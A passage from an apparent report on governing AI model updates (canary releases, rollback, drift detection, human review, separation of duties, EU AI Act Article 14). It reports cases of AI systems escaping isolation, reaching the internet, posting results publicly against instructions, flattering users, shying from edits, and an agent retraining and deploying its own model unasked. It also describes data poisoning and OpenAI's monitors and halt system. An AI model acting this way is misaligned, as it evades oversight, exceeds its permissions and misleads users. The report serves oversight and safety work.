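Before the release, the company should set these limits and decide who can stop it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends that every mandatory check have an owner and a predefined action if it fails. Otherwise, a team that has worked on an update for weeks may find reasons to ignore a bad result.

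### Shadow runs

For the shadow run, the company copies live payments to the candidate and records its decisions without acting on them. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends this step even for new hardware or serving software, because live traffic includes batches and request lengths that a fixed test set does not. A shadow run can reveal that the candidate is too slow at busy times, or that a data field it relies on is often empty in live payments.

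A shadow test, in which a company records the new model's decisions but doesn't act on them, can't show how people will react to those decisions. It also gives one-sided evidence about accuracy. If the new model would have blocked a payment that the current model approved, the company can wait to see whether the cardholder disputes it. But if the new model would have approved a payment that the current model blocked, the company usually never learns which was right. People should review a sample of these blocked payments, because a fraudster who poisons the data hopes to make the new model too lenient.

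Shadow runs work less well for agents. A support agent might look up an account, issue a refund and then write to the customer. In a shadow run it can't issue the refund, so the later steps depend on a guess about what would have happened. The company can either compare only the first action or run the agent on simulated accounts. It also has to give the candidate its own copy of the memory, or the shadow run will change the live agent's memory.

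### Canary releases

A canary release lets the candidate's decisions take effect for a few users. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests about 10% of traffic, with an automatic rollback if the results get worse. It argues that a change can look strong on a curated test set and still fail on unusual documents, which only live traffic will reveal. The company should assign whole customers to the canary, rather than individual payments, so it can match a complaint to the version that caused it.

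The number of users in the canary determines which faults it can detect. If *p*₁ is the share of users who experience a failure with the incumbent and *p*₂ the share with the candidate, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

users. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the test's power). For a rise in failures from 1% to 1.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0247 ÷ 0.000025, or about 7,700 users in each group. If the canary gets 5% of users and the incumbent keeps the rest, about 4,800 canary users are enough, but the company then needs some 96,000 users in total.

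Rare harms are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000 users would take about 785,000 users in each group. In a canary with 7,700 users, a harm that affects one user in 10,000 has a 46% chance of not occurring at all. The company therefore can't wait for a statistically significant difference when a harm is severe. One case, such as the support agent emptying a customer's account, should be enough to stop the release.

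Canaries are also a weak defence against attackers, who can wait until the full release to trigger a backdoor. Missed fraud produces few complaints at first, so in the earlier poisoned-batch example, a canary of the 9 March filter would probably have looked good, with fewer blocked payments and happier shops.

### Waiting periods and wider release

During a waiting period, or soak period, the company keeps the candidate at the same share of traffic to see whether problems develop. Some problems take time to appear, such as a fault that affects only weekend payments or an agent that gets worse as its memory fills. For edited prompts, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to the new version and watching response times, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. That covers a full day, but not a week or the months before fraud reports arrive.

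Waiting is difficult for developers who update very often. A 48-hour wait would span more than nine of Cursor's five-hour cycles. It also delays security fixes, since most users keep the vulnerable version until it ends. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a guardrail system designed to reduce the conflict between waiting and responding quickly. Developers leave the guardrail in service unchanged and add the new version beside it. A router then moves customers to the new version gradually, or back to the old one at once. Developers can also release patterns that recognise specific attacks through a faster route, which lets them respond to urgent threats while they test larger changes.

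As the release widens, the company gets enough data to examine smaller groups of customers and can see whether the servers can handle the load. Attackers may also start to probe the new version, which was hardly worth their effort when it decided only 5% of payments.

The company should avoid extending several updates to more customers at the same time. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a search-ranking system whose live tests combined many changes, so the team could not measure the effect of any single one. If two changes have to overlap, the company can assign each one to customers randomly and independently, so that some customers get neither change, some get only the first, some get only the second, and some get both. Comparing these four groups separates the effects of the changes, but it requires more users and more versions in service, so releasing one change at a time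 is usually simpler.

### The Claude Code post-mortem

From early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

| Released | Change | What users noticed | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
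| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | The agent seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools | 10 April |
| 16 April | New instruction to keep messages short | Worse code | 20 April |

Anthropic's tests did detect the effect of the first change. At medium effort, the model was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic thought this was a good trade, partly because long waits at high effort could make the program appear frozen. Users soon complained, so Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic restored high effort as the default after 34 days. More testing would not have prevented this, because Anthropic had misjudged what users wanted.

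The second change was supposed to clear the old reasoning once when a user came back to an idle session. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

Finding and confirming the cause of the bug took more than a week, partly because it affected only resumed sessions. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version.

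An ordinary canary might have missed this bug too. Suppose one session in 20 goes idle for an hour, and the bug raises the failure rate in those sessions from 10% to 20%. The overall rate then rises only from 10% to 10.5%, and detecting that increase takes about 58,000 sessions in each group. If the developer looks only at resumed sessions, about 200 in each group are enough. An operator who changes how resumed sessions work should therefore measure those sessions separately.

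The third change was an instruction for the model to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it had chosen. After the complaints, it ran a broader set while removing lines of the system prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had released the instruction on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users had never used the new model without it.

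The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, from 26 March to 7 April, and affected different parts of the traffic. The complaints looked to Anthropic like a broad but inconsistent decline, which was hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. A user who had raised the effort setting could still find the agent forgetful, because reversing the first change did not undo the second.

Anthropic has since adopted several measures:

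- More of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- Every edit to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and staff will continue to test the effect of individual lines.
- New tools make prompt edits easier to review and audit, and guidance tells staff to apply instructions meant for one model only to that model.
- Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence will go through a soak period, a broader set of evaluations and a gradual rollout.
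- Its automated code reviewer will see more of the related code. With that context, Opus 4.7 found the second bug in a later trial, while Opus 4.6 did not.

These measures fit the second and third changes well. They would have helped less with the first, because complaints came soon after the release and Anthropic was slow to act on them. Anthropic says users' reports led it to all three problems, so any release plan should include an easy way to report faults.

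### Detecting drift after release

Once the fraud filter is in full service, the company watches for drift. Some detectors follow the error rate. One called DDM compares the current rate with the lowest so far. If *p* is the share of wrong decisions among *n* payments with known outcomes, its standard error is *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In its usual form, DDM raises an alarm when

*p* + *s* ≥ *p*ₘᵢₙ + 3*s*ₘᵢₙ

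where the right side uses the values from the filter's best point. If the lowest error rate was 2% over 10,000 payments, *s*ₘᵢₙ is 0.14 percentage points, and the alarm sounds when the error rate reaches about 2.3%. Another detector, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when it differs significantly from the newer part.

Both depend on knowing which decisions were wrong, so slow fraud reports delay them. Detectors that compare the payments themselves, such as their sizes or countries, can respond immediately. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) therefore run checks on the incoming data live, while anything that depends on correct answers lags by the length of the delay. The live checks can raise false alarms, since Dasari found that inputs can shift without any loss of accuracy.

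The same alarm can have different causes. Suppose a fraud filter's error rate on foreign payments doubles. Fraudsters may have poisoned the training data, a supplier may have started sending amounts in cents instead of euros, or more customers may be travelling. If more customers are travelling, the company should retrain the filter on the new payments, but if the data are faulty or poisoned, the filter would learn the errors in them.

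To narrow down the cause, the company can rerun the current filter on stored payments. If the decisions differ from the recorded ones, something in the software or settings has changed. The company can also compare the filter with the previous version, which still decides 5% of payments. If only the new version has got worse, the update is the likely cause. If both have got worse, the cause is probably the incoming data or a change in the world, and provenance records can then show whether the problem comes from one source. None of these checks proves an attack, and a new kind of fraud is both an attack on customers and a change in the world.

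Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy that takes this uncertainty into account. It retrains the model only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough correct answers have arrived, and the current model has measurably got worse. If there are signs of drift but the other conditions aren't met, it alerts a person. Each retrained model goes through a two-stage canary release, and the policy rolls it back if it performs badly or the data look corrupted.

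The results on 13 data streams, eight real and five partly simulated, were mixed. Before any real drift began, the cautious policy retrained an eighth to a third as often as one that retrained at every alarm, but it scored lower on most of the partly simulated streams. On the stream designed to show the value of rollback, which had corrupted inputs, it rolled back as intended but still lost to policies that just retrained. When the penalty for a retrain was no greater than for a single wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. When the penalty was greater, the cautious policy beat three simpler ones at once on four streams, though only within a certain range of penalties.

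These results show that caution has a downside, since a canary also holds back good updates. But the experiments counted every wrong prediction equally, so they gave no extra weight to avoiding a rare disaster. Canaries are easier to justify where one bad update could empty accounts than where it would slightly worsen film recommendations.

### Rolling back an update

A rollback has to restore more than the model's weights. Lonkar defines an agent's configuration as its model, prompts, memory, tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the rules that constrain it. Restoring only the model could create a combination that nobody has tested, such as an old model with instructions written for its successor. For the fraud filter, the company has to keep the checkpoint, the threshold, the list of trusted merchants, and the code that prepares the data, along with a digest of each. If the company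 uses a hosted model, it can return to an earlier version only while the vendor still offers that version.

Switching back to the old version can take seconds if it is still running and a router can send traffic to it. Otherwise, the company has to load it first. Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, not counting any signature check. Noticing the problem and deciding what to do can take far longer, as Anthropic's 34 days with the first change suggest.

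The company also has to avoid training the same fault into the next candidate. Sadeghian and colleagues' policy suspends retraining after a rollback. If the rollback happened only because the candidate performed badly, a severe enough decline can end the suspension early. If corrupted data caused the rollback, retraining stays suspended until the data recover or a long time limit expires.

Even restoring a complete set of old files doesn't undo what the system did in the meantime. Suppose a faulty version of the support agent saves a false rule about refunds on Wednesday, closes 40 disputes and pays out 12 refunds. When the company restores the old weights on Thursday, the old model reads the false rule, the disputes are still closed and the refunds have already been paid.

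Restoring Tuesday's copy of the memory would remove the false rule, but also every correct note saved since. If each entry and each changed record is labeled with the version that wrote it, the company can review only those the faulty version wrote. It then has to reopen the disputes and try to recover the refunds. It should also keep the faulty version's decisions out of the next training set until someone has checked them.

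Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that some actions cannot be undone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, the chat service the company uses. The model also posted them publicly, as an entry in a contest to train small language models quickly. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking submissions. The only real protection against actions like this is to prevent them. During a canary, the payments company could hold the agent's refunds for a day and cap their total value.

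### Returning to a version with known weaknesses

A rollback can also reopen a security hole. Suppose version 12 of the support agent fixed a flaw that let attackers use a certain prompt to make version 11 reveal customers' addresses. If version 12 turns out to give wrong refunds and the company returns to version 11, the prompt works again. By then more attackers may know about it, especially if the company published a description of the fix. Version 11's signature will still be valid, so a signature check won't block the rollback.

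An attacker might deliberately trigger a rollback. If a canary release is rolled back automatically whenever complaints rise, someone with enough accounts could send false complaints until the vulnerable version returns. Automatic rollback is still useful, but the company should check complaints for signs of a coordinated campaign and also use measures that outsiders can't easily influence, such as crashes and response times.

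The best precaution is to keep security fixes separate from the rest of the update, so that the company can restore an old model while keeping the newest guardrails. This works for guardrails and access rules, but not for a weakness in the model's weights. The company should also keep a list of versions it will not return to, and regularly test the others against attacks discovered since their release. If no old version is safe, the company can switch off the affected function, such as automatic refunds, and have people do the work until a corrected version is ready.

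### OpenAI's release gates and halt system

A company that develops its own models can apply the same approach before customers have access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's path into research, use by staff and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI had tightened its requirements after an incident in July, when one of its models escaped isolation during a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI has held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

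During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out of isolation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also proposes requiring developers at this stage to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model. OpenAI describes full safety cases, the rigorous arguments used in other safety-critical industries, as a goal it is still working towards.

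The move to staff use is a large step because the model gains access to the internet, internal messages, source code and company systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) describes the tests OpenAI runs first. Some check for specific failures, such as the model getting round security restrictions, and others replay records of staff work with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI also checks whether its monitors could detect bad behaviour. Before public release, it runs more safety tests, reviews the alerts from staff use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

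Limited release to staff has revealed problems that tests missed. In July, OpenAI reported that it had given a limited number of staff a model built to work alone for long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that judges a whole session instead of each action separately.

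OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards over the following weeks. This episode is good evidence that a limited release can expose new kinds of failure. It is weaker evidence of how often the safeguards work, because OpenAI gave no counts and had built them with these same failures in mind.

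OpenAI was slower to stop a different model, a research agent that reached the internet through a configuration error on 20 September. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the agent ran for two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

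OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's new halt system, which can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 explains the steps in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because that software stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

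The stop works even if a researcher's program has no off switch of its own. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the models reject all requests from the jobs it covers until it works again. This is sensible for research, where an interruption mostly causes delays. A payments company that did the same would block every purchase, so its filter needs a tested fallback, such as an earlier version or a set of simple rules.

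The 35 seconds apply only to OpenAI's research systems and start when a person or an automated monitor gives the instruction. OpenAI has separate procedures for withdrawing a version of a model that its customers use.

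## Human review of updates

Human reviewers can check a system's individual decisions, such as one blocked payment, or check updates before they take effect. A mistake about a blocked payment harms one customer, while a bad update affects every payment until someone replaces it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways a person can oversee an AI system. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The fraud filter decides each payment in under 100 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person in the loop. But it is updated only once a week, so a person can approve each update.

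Companies need to review both how an update changes a system's overall behavior and the individual decisions the system makes. When Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, each question looked reasonable, and only the falling rate of edits revealed the problem. Individual decisions also need review because someone who approves a fraud filter can't know that it will later wrongly block a particular customer.

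### Where a person can decide

An update passes four points at which a person can usefully intervene.

| Decision | What the reviewer must see | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Admit new data | Source, signature, totals for each supplier and shop, a sample of unusual records | To reject or set aside a batch, even if this delays training |
| Approve a candidate | A list of everything that changed, test results by group, negative flips, a sample of changed decisions, testers' doubts | To withhold approval even if every test passed |
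| Widen a release | Canary results by group, complaints, a list of results that have not arrived yet | To extend the wait or go back a stage |
| Order a stop | The alert, who is affected, whether the fallback works | To stop the system alone, at once and at any hour |

What reviewers notice depends on how the data is presented. The supplier's poisoned batch contained about 40,000 payments from 2,000 shops, an average of 20 per shop. A random sample of 50 payments would probably have included at most one of the 600 false ones, and it would have looked normal. But if the false payments were spread evenly, each of the three shops had 200 of them, ten times the average shop's total. A reviewer who saw totals by shop could have noticed this in a few minutes.

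A reviewer deciding whether to widen a release also needs to know which results are missing. Fraud reports arrive late, so a reviewer who sees only the available results may read "no fraud reported yet" as "no fraud".

The decision to stop a system requires the most authority and must be made in the least time. In September 2026, OpenAI's research agent kept running long after someone began investigating. Whoever is on call should be able to stop a system before investigating, without fear of punishment for a reasonable false alarm.

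*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight, which can be used to check each row of the table. The reviewer needs causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (the relevant information), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An exhausted reviewer may lack self-control, and an engineer whose bonus depends on releasing the candidate may lack the right intentions.

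### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a bad update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, despite doubts from people who were in a position to stop it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in a year. For this one, it combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the model's tendency to agree with users.

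The resulting model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a safety concern because many people ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no evaluation for it. The company had to weigh good test results against a vague objection, and it released the update.

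The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI then promised several changes:

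- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and broaden its other evaluations.
- In some cases it would first offer an update to volunteers, in an "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

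The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to put the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of its testers' judgment (Willison (2025), *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). That criticism is fair, but it doesn't mean the testers' judgment should always prevail. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

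Suppose one update in 20 is harmful, and testers object to 60% of the harmful ones and 10% of the others. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 3 of the 5 harmful ones and to 9 or 10 of the 95 good ones. About 24% of the updates they objected to would be harmful, compared with 5% of all updates. An objection is therefore too weak a reason to cancel an update, but it easily justifies a delay of a few days while someone works out why the update feels wrong.

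The testers' doubts deserved extra weight because the A/B test was not an independent check. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and its A/B tests also measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. A model that learned to flatter users would do well in both. The testers judged the model by a different standard, so they could see a fault that earned high ratings.

OpenAI's more recent practice looks closer to its promises. In 2026 it paused staff access to one model over unwanted actions and held back others that needed more work. But these cases involved visible misconduct or security standards, so they don't show what OpenAI would do today if a few testers disliked a model's tone and every measurement looked good.

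### How well people oversee automated advice

Reviewers can also miss a problem entirely because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and discount evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the study measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, at an error rate of 30%.

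Training people about AI does not reliably solve this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%.

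The effort required to reject a candidate also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. This is a reason to make rejecting a candidate as easy as approving it. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written report and a meeting, more bad candidates will probably get through.

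Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others paid online workers to judge unfamiliar cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public and found no more than 9% automation bias in either group. Its participants made their own identification before they saw the AI's advice. An operator could copy this by asking reviewers for a first opinion before showing them the test results.

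It is also unclear whether a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to combine results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by about half a standard deviation (*g* = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (*g* = −0.35). The team's earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. A reviewer who overrules a test on something it measures well could therefore make decisions worse.

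Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task. That finding is exploratory, but it suggests that reviews of updates should use automated tests to count errors across thousands of cases and people to look for faults that nobody has thought to test for.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such averages are too pessimistic, because most experiments never tell participants whether they were right. They reanalysed the 74 studies from the 2024 review, of which only ten gave feedback in any condition. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the human or AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When they received both, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the margin of error included zero. No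 study had directly compared feedback with no feedback, so something else may explain the difference.

Reviewers at the payments company may wait months to learn whether they approved a bad filter. They could practise on old candidates whose results are now known. Warnings could also direct their attention to doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, calculated from three other language models' ratings. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

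All these experiments tested people who were reviewing individual outputs rather than approving updates, so the numbers don't carry over directly. But the conditions for automation bias are also present in update review. A reviewer who has seen 25 good candidates in a row, each with a favourable test report, has much the same reason to trust the next one as the radiologists had after ten correct suggestions.

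### Green's critique and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. Green found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt faulty algorithms and shift the blame to front-line staff when something goes wrong. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, also quotes the point that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

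In an experiment described by the European Commission (2025), about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A company relying on them to catch discrimination would have been falsely reassured.

Green proposes making institutions responsible instead of individual overseers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public would then have a chance to review that justification.

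Some replies accept much of the criticism but want to keep human oversight where it works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* uses its four conditions to separate useful oversight from the kind Green criticises. In a policy brief, the German research institute ZEW (2023) proposes testing human oversight and argues that nobody should rely on it if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

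The payments company could test its own reviewers this way. It could secretly put ten faulty candidates from past years among 40 good ones, with safeguards to keep the faulty ones out of service, and count how many of the ten the reviewers reject. If they reject nine and approve most of the good ones, their approval is worth having, but if they reject only three, it adds little.

Green's critique covers human judgement of single decisions, and it applies less strongly to reviewing updates. A reviewer who gets one candidate update a week can spend hours on it, ask for another test and consult colleagues. This advantage disappears if updates arrive faster than people can read them.

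### The arithmetic of speed

A five-hour cycle like Cursor's produces about 34 candidates a week. Suppose each candidate changes many outputs, and a reviewer reads 300 of them at two minutes each. Reviewing one candidate then takes ten hours, and two more are ready by the time the reviewer finishes. Reviewing every candidate this way would take 340 hours a week, the full working time of eight or nine people. The payments company has one candidate a week, so it needs only ten hours.

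Developers who update quickly have four main ways to reduce this work. The hours below assume the same two minutes per output.

| Remedy | What people review each week | Hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | 300 outputs from each of three high-risk candidates | 30 | A harmful update may land in the low-risk tier |
| Sampling | 30 changed outputs from each of 34 candidates | 34 | Rare faults escape |
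| Approval of limits | The automatic limits, any breaches, and 300 outputs from one candidate | 10, plus time for the limits and breaches | The limits cover only what someone chose to measure |
| Slower release | 300 outputs from one weekly candidate | 10 | Fixes arrive later, and each release contains more changes |

Risk tiers work only if the company can recognise a risky update in advance. OpenAI expected its April update to be fairly subtle, and afterwards concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The tier should therefore depend on what an update could affect, not on how large it looks. For the payments company, any change to refund rules would belong in the top tier, even if an engineer edited only one word.

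Reviewers should concentrate on outputs that changed, because they learn nothing new about the update from unchanged ones. If 5% of the changed outputs are harmful, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one. If 1% are harmful, the chance is only 26%. Tired or trusting reviewers are more likely to miss harmful outputs in the sample. At the 5% rate, a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful output if reviewers recognise every one they read. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 78%, and they need 119 outputs to get back to 95%. Reviewers should also see extra cases from small or vulnerable groups, which a random sample may leave out.

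People can approve limits instead of individual updates by deciding in advance which tests a candidate must pass and by what margin. Software then releases any candidate within the limits and alerts a person about the rest. A developer can therefore keep releasing every five hours. This approach would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no limit for sycophancy. Someone still has to use the system regularly, look for faults the tests don't measure, and revise the limits.

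The simplest remedy is to release updates less often, which gives reviewers time to think. A developer can still train several candidates a day but release only one a week. This would set Cursor back somewhat, because its training depends on fresh feedback. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route.

The fraud filter's weekly schedule already leaves time for a thorough review, and the company has little reason to update faster. For a coding assistant on a five-hour cycle, it is reasonable to apply automatic limits to every candidate, check a small sample of each one's changed outputs, and have people fully review one version a week and anything in the top tier. A small team cannot realistically make 34 careful approvals a week, so a developer who reports that many should expect questions about how long each one took.

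### Separation of duties

Careful review is of little use if the person who makes a change can also approve it. Separation of duties, which banks use for large transfers, means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. This protects against both dishonesty and mistakes.

At the payments company, one engineer could train the candidate, a second could run the tests, and a manager outside the team could approve the release. The release software would accept only a candidate whose digest matches the one the manager signed. The engineer who trained the candidate should not be able to edit the tests, the limits or the approval log. xAI said that a rogue employee changed Grok's system prompt in each of two incidents in 2025. With these controls, an employee acting alone would have had to bypass the release software to do so.

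A second approval adds less protection if both reviewers read the same summary. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of faulty updates. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 9%, but if they rely on the same misleading chart, both may miss nearly the same 30%. To make their errors less likely to overlap, one reviewer could examine the data and the other the changed decisions. Stopping a system should require only one person, but restarting it should require two.

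The same rule has to apply to AI agents. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a controlled experiment from September 2026 in which a coding agent maintained an application that ran on the same model as the agent. The researchers asked the agent to fix the application's wrong answers. Without being told to train or replace anything, the agent retrained the shared model and deployed the new version for the application and for future copies of itself.

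Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application offered an obvious fix. Capable models proposed retraining without any hint but were less reliable at carrying out the whole replacement. Irregular, a company that studies AI security, also showed that such retraining could make a model retain sensitive information or lose a learned refusal. The experiment shows that this can happen, but because it gave the agent everything it needed, it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary companies.

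The agent had in effect proposed the update, chosen the data, trained the candidate and approved its release. Each step can be legitimate engineering work. Irregular concludes that permission to maintain software should not include permission to change the model. It says an operator should authorise model changes separately, and someone should evaluate and approve the resulting model before it enters service. The payments company could let an agent prepare a candidate but block the agent's account from releasing one. The approving account must belong to a person, because otherwise an agent could use a second account to approve its own work.

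### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The fraud filter is exempt, but a credit-scoring system would be covered. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that this oversight is meant for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

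The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

A separate article requires the operator to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, *Article 14* also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

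The EU has postponed these duties without weakening them. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that most stand-alone high-risk uses, including credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027. The remaining high-risk systems have until August 2028.

The list is weak on automation bias. Wrong AI advice lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan even though they had learned to evaluate AI output critically, so awareness of the bias alone may satisfy the list's wording without protecting anyone. An operator would have better evidence that its oversight works if it tested its overseers with planted errors.

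Article 14 is also mainly about a system in operation. Of the four decision points for an update, it directly covers only the stop, and it does not require a person to approve each new version. But the duty to understand the system's limits still applies after an update, and an overseer who learned the weaknesses of January's credit model may be wrong about July's. The company would therefore have to tell its overseers what each update changed and give them time to try the new version before they supervise it.

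## Getting planned changes approved in advance

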